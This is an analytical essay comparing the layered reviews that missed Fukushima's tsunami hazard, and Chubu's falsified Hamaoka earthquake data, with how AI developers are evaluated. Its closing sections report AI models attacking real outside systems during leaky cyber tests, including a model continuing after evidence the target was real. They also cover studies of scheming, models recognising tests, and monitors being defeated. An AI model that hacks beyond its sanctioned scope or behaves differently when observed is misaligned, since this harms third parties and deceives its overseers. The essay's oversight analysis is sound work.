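Reviewers may come to share assumptions without anyone deciding that they should. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) is the best-known account in sociology of how this happens. It argued that the influence of the state and the professions had replaced competition as the main reason organisations in the same field become so similar, and that they can grow more alike even while trying to change.

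They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other bodies whose approval an organisation needs. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to another.

Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of their examples, the New York public television station WNET. The station depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants then proposed replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure. This made the station resemble other broadcasters.

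All three pressures appear in the history of the tsunami estimate. Operators followed the NSC's guides because they needed the commission's approval. The utilities all adopted one method to estimate a hazard whose size nobody knew, and TEPCO later justified its inaction partly by what other bodies had left out of their plans. The method came from a professional society.

The IAEA openly encouraged convergence by making harmonisation an aim of its reviews. It also intended to use the results to improve its safety standards, so a review could lead it to correct an inadequate standard. But reviewers tied each finding to a paragraph of an existing standard, so they could not easily report gaps in the standards.

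The theory only partly explains the accident. DiMaggio and Powell wrote about the structure and practices of organisations, and similarity is not in itself a mistake. The utilities may have adopted the same method mainly because they thought it was the best available. Beckert (2010) objected that research in this tradition had concentrated on convergence, and argued that the same pressures can also make institutions diverge. Both happened in Japan's nuclear industry, where the operators of Onagawa and Tokai-2 used the same method as TEPCO but had better-protected plants. The three pressures explain the spread of the method better than they explain what each company did with its result.

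### The layers at Fukushima Daiichi

The bodies that reviewed Fukushima Daiichi examined different questions, so the tsunami height received less scrutiny than the number of reviewers suggested. NISA came closest to asking about the height, in 2002 and 2009, but left the technical work to TEPCO. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion was not a reviewer, but the table includes it for comparison because it had used its own evidence to study the earthquake that TEPCO's tsunami estimate left out.

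| Body | Question it asked | Whose data it used | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | How high is the tsunami from the standard earthquakes? | The society's list of earthquakes, with its own data on the site | Changes to its own plant |
| Japan Society of Civil Engineers | How should a nuclear plant calculate its tsunami height? | Historical earthquakes and recorded wave heights | Nothing |
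| NISA | Does the plant comply with the rules in force? | Mainly TEPCO's | Compliance with existing rules, but with no clear power to order upgrades to newer standards |
| NSC | Does the licence application satisfy the guides? | The application NISA had already reviewed | Nothing directly, though operators followed its guides |
| JNES | Are the equipment and the operator's analyses sound? | The operators' reports and its own inspections and analyses | Nothing directly, since it supported NISA |
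| IAEA review of NISA, 2007 | Does the regulator work as IAEA standards require? | NISA's self-assessment, presentations and interviews | Nothing |
| IAEA missions to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2007 and 2008 | How did the plant withstand the earthquake, and were its design values adequate? | Japanese investigations and visits to the plant | Nothing |
| Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion | Where could large earthquakes occur? | Its own research | Nothing |

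## How nuclear regulation and peer review changed after 2011

Japan replaced its nuclear regulators the year after the accident, European regulators re-examined the European Union's nuclear plants, and the IAEA promised stronger peer reviews. These reforms made many plants safer against floods and blackouts, but did less to give reviewers information about hazards that was independent of the operator. In 2026, a scandal over earthquake data at the Hamaoka plant in Shizuoka prefecture showed that reviewers still needed such information.

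### The Nuclear Regulation Authority and its standards

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the NSC in September 2012. It is outside the economy ministry, and it both writes the standards and reviews the applications, work that NISA and the NSC had divided between them.

The NRA can also require existing plants to meet new standards, whereas NISA could only ask for a back-check, and TEPCO let its own continue for years while its reactors kept operating. A reactor now stays shut until it passes the review, so delay costs the operator money. Every Japanese reactor had stopped within 14 months of the accident. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that fifteen had resumed operation by September 2026 and another 17 were under review.

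The NRA's standards took effect in July 2013 and changed how an operator sets its design-basis tsunami. The operator must consider earthquakes on the plate boundary, undersea faults, landslides and volcanic activity, and combinations in which one could trigger another. The design-basis tsunami must exceed the heights and flooded areas that researchers infer from sand layers and other geological traces, as well as those in historical records. If a government body has assessed tsunamis near the site, the operator must examine how its own assumptions differ and adopt what a cautious estimate requires. It must also estimate how often a tsunami would exceed the design basis.

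Most of these rules correspond to something that went wrong at Fukushima Daiichi. Under them, TEPCO could not have waited for a professional society's opinion on the tsunami of 869 while running the plant on a tsunami estimate that left it out. TEPCO would also have had to explain to the regulator why using its own list of earthquakes was safer than using the 2002 evaluation by the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. The NRA now requires operators to consider that kind of evidence.

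The operator still chooses which earthquakes to simulate, runs the simulations and submits the results. The NRA questions those results, sometimes for years, and the operator responds with further calculations of its own. This review is much stricter than NISA's, and the reviewers have a better list of things to ask about, but they depend on the operator for most of the answers.

### Stress tests in Japan and Europe

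Before NISA closed, it began reassessing the country's plants. In a primary assessment, operators reported how much safety margin each plant had under conditions like those at Fukushima, and NISA reviewed the reports before a reactor could restart after its regular inspection. A secondary assessment, closer to the European stress tests, was to evaluate each plant as a whole.

At the government's request, an IAEA team visited Japan in late January 2012 to review this process. The team met NISA, JNES and Kansai Electric Power, and went to Kansai's Ohi plant to see an example. The team's leader, James Lyons, said that NISA's instructions and its review process were "generally consistent with IAEA Safety Standards" (IAEA 2012). The team praised NISA for getting emergency measures in place promptly and for sending staff to check them on site. It asked for clearer guidance to operators, more meetings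 with people living near plants, and more thorough treatment of earthquake margins and severe accidents in the secondary assessment.

The team's final report added that upgrades to increase the margin against earthquakes and tsunamis should be checked against IAEA standards, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Japan's stress tests* (2012). This was more than the 2007 team had asked for. The favourable overall finding was a judgement on NISA's procedure, and it came about eight months before the NRA replaced NISA. The two events do not strictly conflict, since an agency can run one sensible exercise and still deserve abolition for its record. But the IAEA's finding alone gave readers little idea how badly NISA had lost the confidence of Japan's parliament, whose commission reported that July.

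A flood margin also depends on the estimated water height, so an estimate that is too low makes a plant look safer than it is. In 2010, the main buildings of units 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi, which stood at 10 m, would have had a margin of 3.9 m over TEPCO's estimate of 6.1 m, and almost 6.9 m over the licensed height of 3.122 m.

Within weeks of the Fukushima accident, European governments agreed that every nuclear plant in the EU should undergo a stress test, and Switzerland and Ukraine joined in. Operators assessed their own plants, national regulators reviewed the assessments, and teams from other countries reviewed the national reports. Operators had to assume that the plant lost its grid power, then its generators, then its ultimate heat sink, however unlikely they thought this was. They also had to identify "cliff edges", meaning the water level at which essential equipment would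 fail and the number of hours before the fuel would then be damaged.

This kind of test does not depend on a correct tsunami estimate or on anyone's view of the Japan Trench. At Fukushima Daiichi, it would have shown that the seawater pumps were in danger from water a little above 4 m and the main buildings from water above 10 m. The test does not estimate how likely such a flood is, so a manager could still have called it impossible. But he would have had to defend that claim for a specific height, on a coastline where tsunamis had exceeded 10 m many times, and everyone reading the report would have known that the plant could not survive it. Protecting a basement is also much easier than resolving a disagreement among seismologists, so it is useful to know the water level at which the basement floods.

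The European stress tests gave reviewers a good view of the plants' weaknesses, including missing rules on backup heat sinks and possible flooding problems at Sizewell B, but a poorer view of the hazards themselves. Countries had estimated floods and earthquakes in different ways, and the peer reviewers had a few months to read reports that used the operators' figures. One of their main recommendations was that European regulators should write common guidance on natural hazards. Common guidance could help countries with lax methods, but it also makes it more likely that every country leaves out the same thing.

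At an IAEA meeting in March 2012, Richard Meserve, who chaired the International Nuclear Safety Group, said that countries had worked independently and used different approaches in their national reviews, yet recommended fairly consistent actions. According to World Nuclear News, he took this as a sign that they had not overlooked anything significant. That inference is sound only if the reviewers would not all have missed the same issue for the same reason. They all had the same accident in mind, so one would expect them to agree about flooding, long blackouts and the loss of the heat sink, which had just destroyed three reactors. Their agreement is good evidence that the recommended actions were sensible, but poor evidence about hazards that played no part in the accident.

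### The IAEA's Action Plan

The IAEA's member states endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety on 22 September 2011. Its twelve main actions included strengthening peer reviews, national regulators and the agency's safety standards. An IAEA report on regulatory effectiveness after the accident (IAEA, 2013) describes what the agency's staff then did.

After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA added a module to the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), its peer review of national regulators, on how each country had responded to the accident. It used the module in every later mission and put more weight on reviewing a country's regulations comprehensively. When the IAEA analysed the module's results, it found "no major implications for the regulatory regimes of the reviewed countries".

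This could mean that the other countries' regulators were in good order, or that the module could not detect the kind of fault NISA had. The analysts could not tell which was true from its results, because the module covered what regulators had done since the accident, and every regulator had done something. Applying the module to a regulator known to have missed a hazard would have been a better test. The 2007 mission to NISA provided material for such a test, because its findings could be compared with what investigators later learned about the agency.

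The 2013 report also drew on reviews by other groups, including the regulators of countries with Canadian-designed reactors, the regulators of countries with Soviet-designed reactors, and European and Ibero-American groups. Members of the groups based on reactor type know one another's reactors well, which helps them find design faults. It does not help them assess the tsunami hazard from the sea floor, which does not depend on the type of reactor.

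The IAEA also reviewed its own safety requirements and amended them only slightly. The most relevant change requires designers to provide a margin for natural hazards more severe than the design basis, and to protect the equipment needed as a last resort to prevent a large radioactive release. This brings the logic of the stress tests into the standards. It would have helped at Fukushima Daiichi if someone had applied it to the plant, but the IAEA still had no power to require that.

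### The reviews of 2016 and 2020

The first IRRS team to review the NRA came to Tokyo in January 2016. It was much larger than the 2007 team, with 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff, and it covered research reactors, waste and radiation sources as well as power plants. Its leader, Philippe Jamet, had taken part in the 2007 visit for the IAEA. The team did not review current work at Fukushima Daiichi because other IAEA missions had dealt with it, though some members watched an inspection there.

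Two of the good practices in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) concern the failures of 2011. The government had created an independent regulator with greater powers, the NRA, which had quickly written the lessons on natural hazards, severe accidents and the upgrading of existing plants into Japanese law. The review team also wrote that the NRA was applying the new rules strictly and openly in its reviews of restart applications. As in 2007, the team used the regulator's self-assessment, interviews and site visits, and compared its findings with IAEA standards.

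The team's strongest criticism was about inspection. Jamet told reporters that the Japanese rules were complex and rigid, and that inspectors "should be allowed to go where they want" at any time. Yamaguchi (2016) reported for the Associated Press that Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who had helped the team, said the 2007 mission had raised the same problem and Japan had never acted on it. By 2016, the agency that received the 2007 criticism no longer existed.

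Another team came in January 2020 to review Japan's response to the 2016 findings. By then the government had amended the law and given inspectors stronger powers. The team closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020). Peer review worked on inspections, but slowly. One foreign team identified a defect in the law, a second identified it again when Japan had not fixed it, and a third confirmed the repair 13 years after the first finding. Any experienced regulator, however, could have recognised this defect from an interview.

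The 2020 team's main task was to check the actions taken on an existing list, so a subject that the 2016 team had overlooked had little chance of coming up. Five of the 12 outside experts had been on the 2016 team, as had one of the IAEA's experts. Their return saved time, and they knew what the original advice had meant, but it left fewer people to bring a new perspective. At the government's request, the team also reviewed the transport of radioactive material, and most of its new recommendations were about that.

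The IAEA again listed "the harmonization of regulatory approaches" among the mission's aims. According to its record of a policy discussion between the team and the NRA, regulators in most countries benefit from frequent formal and informal communication with operators, and their staff can gain from attending the operators' training courses. This is sensible advice for reactor operation, because operators know their machines best, but it is riskier for a country whose previous regulator had relied on the industry's expertise and come to share its confidence. Inspectors who learn hazard assessment on an operator's course will tend to see hazards as the operator does.

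### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka plant is about 200 km west of Tokyo, in the area where seismologists expect a great earthquake on the Nankai Trough. The government had the plant shut down in 2011. Chubu applied to the NRA for a review of unit 4 in 2014 and of unit 3 in 2015 so that it could restart both.

Much of the review concerned the design-basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) reports that the NRA broadly approved Chubu's figure in September 2023, more than nine years after the first application, and its design-basis tsunami in October 2024. NISA never reviewed Fukushima Daiichi for as long or as thoroughly.

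In February 2025 the NRA received a tip through Japan's whistleblower protection system. Its staff interviewed the informant and met Chubu several times, and in December the company admitted misconduct (The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026)). Chubu made the misconduct public on 5 January 2026. Two days later the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said the NRA would scrap the review, including the parts it had already approved.

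Engineers estimate ground motion by simulating the same earthquake many times, with small differences in the conditions, because each run gives a somewhat different wave. Chubu told the NRA that it had produced 20 waves and taken the one closest to their average as the "representative wave". According to a Kyodo story, Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant*, it had really done this in two other ways:

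- It generated many sets of 20, each with its own average wave, and chose among the sets. Chubu found at least 105 cases between 2012 and the financial year 2021.
- It chose the representative wave first and then picked the others so that it looked average. Chubu found at least three cases, all from the financial year 2018.

A simplified model shows how far each trick can lower the average. Suppose one number measures a wave's strength, and the simulated values follow a bell curve around the true average with standard deviation σ. The average of an honest set of 20 typically lies within σ/√20, or about 0.22σ, of the true one. An engineer who produces a hundred such sets and keeps the weakest gets a result about 0.56σ too low on average. An engineer who produces only a hundred waves and keeps the weakest 20 gets a result about 1.4σ too low, and can still truthfully say that the representative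 wave is the one closest to the set's average.

| How the 20 waves were chosen | Expected error in the average |
|---|---|
| One honest set of 20 | none, with a scatter of 0.22σ |
| Weakest of 100 sets | 0.56σ too low |
| Weakest 20 of 100 waves | 1.4σ too low |

Real waves differ across many frequencies, so the actual selection must have been messier than in this model. But the model shows how the data could pass a careful review. Every wave in the file could be a correct simulation, and a reviewer who checked the 20 waves for errors might find none, because the falsehood was in the account of where the waves had come from.

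In September 2026, a committee of outside lawyers reported false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 suspect ground-motion assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). It found that the falsification began no later than 2012 and attributed it partly to pressure from senior managers, who were unhappy about delays to the restart. The top managers had harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the permit, though the committee did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation (ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026)).

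If that is right, the NRA's strictness in keeping reactors shut until they passed review gave operators a strong motive to make their figures look better as well as to improve safety. The timing complicates this explanation, because in 2012 Chubu had not yet applied for a review and the new standards did not exist. Pressure over a slow review may explain how long the practice lasted better than how it began.

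Colleagues had tried to stop it, but Chubu's own report acknowledged that nobody had acted on several internal warnings from 2018 onwards. The committee found that senior managers had dismissed the warnings of 2019 and 2021. People at TEPCO had also known about a danger years before the regulator did. At Hamaoka, however, someone eventually went to the NRA, which took the information seriously.

The NRA then had some difficulty finding out what had happened. Five of its officials spent four hours at Chubu's headquarters in January, and one of them told reporters the investigation would take more than a few months (The Japan News' *Japan’s Nuclear Watchdog Investigating Responsibility in Chubu Electric’s Data Fraud Case* (2026)). Chubu had no written criteria for selecting representative waves, which limited even its own inquiry. On 1 July the NRA's staff disclosed that the company had overwritten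 data after their investigation, and Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*).

Chubu withdrew its applications in September, becoming the first operator to do so because of its own fraud. Its president and chairman resigned. On 26 November it submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and announced penalties for seven former executives, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

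Both IRRS missions to the NRA took place while Chubu was producing these data. In 2016 the reviewers praised the way the NRA handled restart applications, and two of the applications then under review were for Hamaoka. It would be unfair to blame the reviewers for missing a fraud that the NRA itself could not see. An IRRS mission examines how a regulator works, so its reviewers can confirm that the regulator asks operators for the right analyses without learning whether those analyses are true.

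### Whether the regulator should calculate for itself

Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, told The Japan News that ground motion work is so specialised that Chubu may have had no one able to supervise it. Regulators face the same difficulty, and one obvious answer is for them to run some of the simulations themselves.

On 24 November 2026 Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the lower house, asked the NRA to do this to prevent a recurrence. The NRA declined, according to his party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. Yamanaka had said in January that safety was "the first and foremost responsibility" of operators (The Independent's *Watchdog halts a Japanese nuclear plant's safety review*). Nuclear law usually follows this principle, with good reason, because a regulator that has produced a figure finds it harder to criticise that figure later. Specialists are also scarce, and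 the 2016 mission had advised the NRA to work harder at attracting them.

The principle settles who must pay for an error and who must correct it. It does not require the regulator to accept the operator's results unchecked, and the operator would still be responsible if the regulator spot-checked one earthquake in ten. In the model above, a regulator that ran 20 waves of its own would expect its average to differ from an honest operator's by about 0.32σ. If the operator had picked the weakest 20 of 100 waves, the difference would be more than four times that. If it had picked the weakest of 100 sets, the difference would be less than twice the expected amount, which could be chance in a single case. The selection would become obvious over a few dozen cases, since an honest operator's averages would be too high about as often as too low.

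Repeating TEPCO's calculation would have helped much less at Fukushima Daiichi. There is no sign that TEPCO cheated in its 2002 simulations. If NISA had rerun all 145 of them with the same earthquakes, it would have got about 5.7 m again, which would have seemed to confirm TEPCO's estimate.

| Check by the regulator | Earthquake missing from the list, as at Fukushima Daiichi | Waves selected to look weak, as at Hamaoka |
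|---|---|---|
| Repeat the operator's calculation | Would have confirmed the low figure | Would probably have exposed the selection |
| Choose the earthquakes afresh, with other experts | Could have exposed the gap | Would have raised doubts, though the operator could have blamed the different earthquakes |
| Ask at what level the plant fails | Would have shown the danger above 10 m | Would have shown the shaking at which equipment fails, if the operator's analysis was honest |
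| Protect and follow up whistleblowers | Could have brought the 15.7 m calculation to NISA years earlier | Exposed it in 2025, after about 13 years |

Choosing afresh which earthquakes to consider is the most demanding of these tasks, because the regulator needs people who did not learn about the hazard from the operators' documents. It does not have to employ them all and can consult outside seismologists and geologists, as NISA could have done in 2009.

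## What the case implies for AI oversight built on common frameworks

Reviewers of advanced AI also get most of their information from the companies they review. A few developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable systems, and companies have supplied most of what the public knows about the risks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The companies also write many of the rules they follow. Several have committed to testing for severe risks and reducing them, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has catalogued what their policies have in common. Developers could miss a danger that none of these policies covers, and so could outside reviewers who start from the same documents.

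### Comparisons with nuclear safety

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between Fukushima and AI oversight. It draws on Juraku and Sugawara, who found that nuclear governance in Japan encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so that serious problems persisted while everyone followed the formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues fear the same at AI companies, which may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without outside regulators knowing. They want NIST, the US standards institute, to revise its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework so that developers record how they weigh risks and show that they are looking for new ones.

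TEPCO's decision in 2008 to set aside the 15.7 m result and wait for the Japan Society of Civil Engineers can fairly be called strategic overlooking. A rule requiring managers to write down their reasons might have exposed it. The term fits the 2002 calculation less well. The engineers used the society's list of earthquakes, which left out the one that mattered, so they had nothing uncomfortable to overlook. Even a complete record of their reasoning would not have mentioned that earthquake.

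*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes work on domestic AI safety rules as quite optimistic about borrowing from nuclear regulation. The proposals include setting acceptable levels of risk in advance, requiring developers to show that they stay below those levels, and investigating accidents and near misses. The Fukushima case is a warning about the first two, because TEPCO could show that its plant met the licensed tsunami height even though that height was too low.

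*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions, including an AI counterpart to the IAEA. But the IAEA could only advise Japan, so an AI agency with the same powers would also depend on governments and companies choosing to follow its advice.

The comparison between nuclear power and AI is stronger for how reviewers work than for the accidents they try to prevent. Critics object that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, none of which applies to AI. Kierans and colleagues answer that they are comparing AI with civil power stations, but concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. A 2023 commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS also found useful lessons in the nuclear experience, while denying that the two technologies match one to one.

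### Who supplies the evidence, sets the scope and must act

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, test AI developers' models under voluntary agreements, as described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The specialist evaluators METR and Apollo Research test models from outside the companies and have begun to place staff inside them. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, which commits them to internal controls, an internal oversight team, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

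The table compares these reviews with the IAEA's 2007 review of NISA.

| Review | Main evidence | Scope | What the findings could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA review of NISA, 2007 | NISA's self-assessment, presentations and interviews | Agreed with Japan | Nothing |
| CAISI and UK institute | Their own tests, using access the company gives | Voluntary agreement | Nothing |
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR's own tests | AI research ability only | Nothing |
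| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal systems and conversations with staff | Broad, covering models, safety practices and incidents | Nothing, but METR can publish without permission |
| Apollo staff inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Material and staff that OpenAI makes available | Four agreed claims | Nothing, but Apollo can publish its conclusions |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Not specified | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Nothing in law |

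Some AI reviewers now have much better evidence than the IAEA's team had in 2007. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models and other internal data, and let METR interview its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

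METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder for others to check. He also argued that publishing the details would worsen the risk METR was studying, which is a serious reason to withhold them. But METR had said that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers must trust METR's interpretation.

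A review's scope can still leave out important questions. In September 2026, METR (2026) reported on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, which it had access to for ten business days through the company's programming interface. METR used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with the thresholds in its own policies, or assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

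In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

Under the White House accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection function as intended, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*. An auditor could truthfully answer yes even if the company had designed its controls for the wrong dangers. The IAEA's reviews of individual nuclear plants had the same limitation because they took the design-basis tsunami as given.

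None of these reviewers can order a company to change anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is an improvement on NISA, which never published a comparable doubt about TEPCO's estimate of tsunami height, though Anthropic could keep to its own view of the threshold.

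Japan's parliamentary commission criticised regulators for "letting operators apply regulations on a voluntary basis", as quoted by The Conversation. The US government has chosen a similar arrangement for AI. Trump praised AI companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### The test environments that were open to the internet

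To test whether a model can attack computer systems, developers give it a simulated network to break into. The network is supposed to have no connection to real systems. In 2026 some of these networks were connected to real systems, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into systems belonging to outside organisations.

All four companies had used the same testing partner, Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular confirmed that the breaches were part of one issue and said it had told the developers in late July. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had left the test systems connected to the internet while the models had been told they were in a simulation.

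In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That attack had a separate cause, but it prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude had compromised three organisations, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), and disclosed them at the end of the month. Irregular was alerting developers at about the same time, so either company's work could have prompted the other's.

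OpenAI also reported a case involving Irregular. Meta confirmed in early August that its model had broken into a third-party service, but only after The Information reported the breach (Engadget, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). Google was last, with Bloomberg reporting on 18 September that the company had confirmed its Gemini model broke into three company systems in May.

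Irregular was slow to give a full account. On 7 August it declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If it had told Google in late July, it already knew of a fourth case. It may have stayed silent because it owed its client confidentiality. A week later Irregular published an account of what had gone wrong, but did not give the total number of real systems that models had attacked. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that the account's wording made several compromises sound like one.

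Constantin argued that these events reveal more about supplier management than about the models' abilities. One faulty arrangement at one supplier is weaker evidence of dangerous capability than four companies independently losing control of four models, which would be strong evidence. The arrangement resembles the basement at Fukushima Daiichi, where a single flood disabled backup equipment.

It was only partly a shared omission. The developers knew that a model might attack real systems, which is why the tests were supposed to be isolated. Seismologists had to discover a new hazard off Fukushima, but this case required only a check that the network was closed, and the companies appear to have relied on Irregular for it. The better parallel is the IAEA's 2007 team, which accepted assurances it could have tested. The test runs also went unnoticed for about two months, so the companies' monitoring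 failed as well as the isolation.

The models' behaviour was also a problem, and Constantin's explanation gives it too little weight. Anthropic reported that in all four runs against one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after encountering evidence that the system was real. In two of them, it treated the organisation as part of the exercise in its written reasoning. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and decided it was not, partly because the computer's date was in 2026.

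The false statement that the network was closed therefore weakened two safeguards. It made the developers less likely to look for an open connection, and it gave the models a reason to dismiss signs of one. More reviewers would not have helped if they had relied on the same statement.

### Where the comparison with Fukushima breaks down

Japanese engineers had about 400 years of tsunami records and a layer of sand left by a much older tsunami. The first AI systems capable of attacks like those at Irregular are only a few years old, so AI reviewers cannot estimate how often a severe failure will occur or set a limit comparable to the 10,000-year standard for natural hazards at nuclear plants. The short record also makes them less likely to mistake the largest past event for the largest possible one.

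ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and cited 80 incidents that the state says show a loss of control. OpenAI may dispute how the state classifies them. Even if all 80 were proven, they would be a poor basis for estimating how often such failures occur, because a company that looks harder for failures will find more of them.

Unlike a tsunami, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. Special training reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3, but OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might come from models getting better at recognising tests.

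Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of the situations that it treats as real, and never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the testers observe a rate of

(1 − r)b.

A model that misbehaves in 0.4% of tests would have a true misbehaviour rate of 0.4% if it never recognised a test, but 4% if it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those. A second evaluator with similar tests would get about the same low figure and seem to confirm the result. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how often the model recognises tests, and it might still misbehave in a test it recognised.

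In the incidents at Irregular, models made the opposite error and treated real systems as part of a test. A model might therefore behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test, then damage real systems because it mistakes them for part of one.

AI risks also change faster than tsunami risks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR published its finding about Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. TEPCO's plan to finish its tsunami evaluation ten years after the guide changed was too slow, but the hazard at the trench stayed the same throughout. By the time a reviewer correctly assesses an AI model, the developer may already have replaced it.

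AI developers can also respond faster than nuclear plant operators. Raising the ground under a reactor is impractical, but a developer can close a network connection in minutes or stop using a model.

### The case for more common standards

Fukushima could also be an argument for common standards. Japan wrote its own rules, and applying IAEA standards on prehistoric evidence would probably have produced a higher tsunami estimate than TEPCO's. Having too few common standards may weaken AI oversight too.

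NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who work without uniform rules, have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. The White House accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for evaluators working inside a company (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). The public learned about a single fault by Irregular from four separate companies over seven weeks. A common duty to report would probably have made the whole case public in July.

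A common test is harder to justify. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that nobody had worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If she is right, a standard set of tests would spread today's weak methods to every reviewer, just as the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' 2002 tsunami assessment method spread the same gap to every Japanese utility.

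A list of hazards shared by reviewers is less useful the more hazards it omits. AI is new and changes quickly, so its lists probably omit more than those for reactors do. This favours common rules on access, reporting and publication, along with a minimum set of tests that reviewers must supplement with their own. For example, a rule that every developer must report a breach within days applies even if nobody foresaw how the breach would happen.

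The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, as Kierans and colleagues explain. The European Commission can also designate models below that figure. The fixed number makes this common rule easy to check, and the Commission's power to go beyond it lets officials act when the number is wrong. NISA's guides for tsunami heights gave it no comparable power.

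Under the accord, the signatory companies are to meet regularly and set the standards, while Irregular is preparing a paper on best practices for containing cyber tests. Both have useful knowledge, and Irregular has learned from a serious mistake. But TEPCO's referral to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers showed the drawback of asking the people who wrote a standard whether it needs changing. Containment standards would be more reliable if people with no part in the 2026 tests also wrote and checked them.

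### Hazard evidence from outside the developer

TEPCO's regulators relied mainly on TEPCO's calculations, while the best challenge to those calculations came from seismologists in another part of government. AI reviewers could similarly seek evidence that no developer controls.

AI companies have made small attempts at outside testing. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company's tests could expose dangers the other's had missed, though two developers may share many assumptions. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. The last two examples suggest that a fresh examiner can find faults quickly, although companies have more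 reason to publicise faults they can fix.

Organisations that suffer a breach are another source, because they have records of what happened on their own systems. A public body could collect these records without a developer's permission. Its role would resemble that of the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which assembled its own evidence about the Japan Trench. The body would learn only of breaches that the victims noticed, and it would be little help with failures inside a company.

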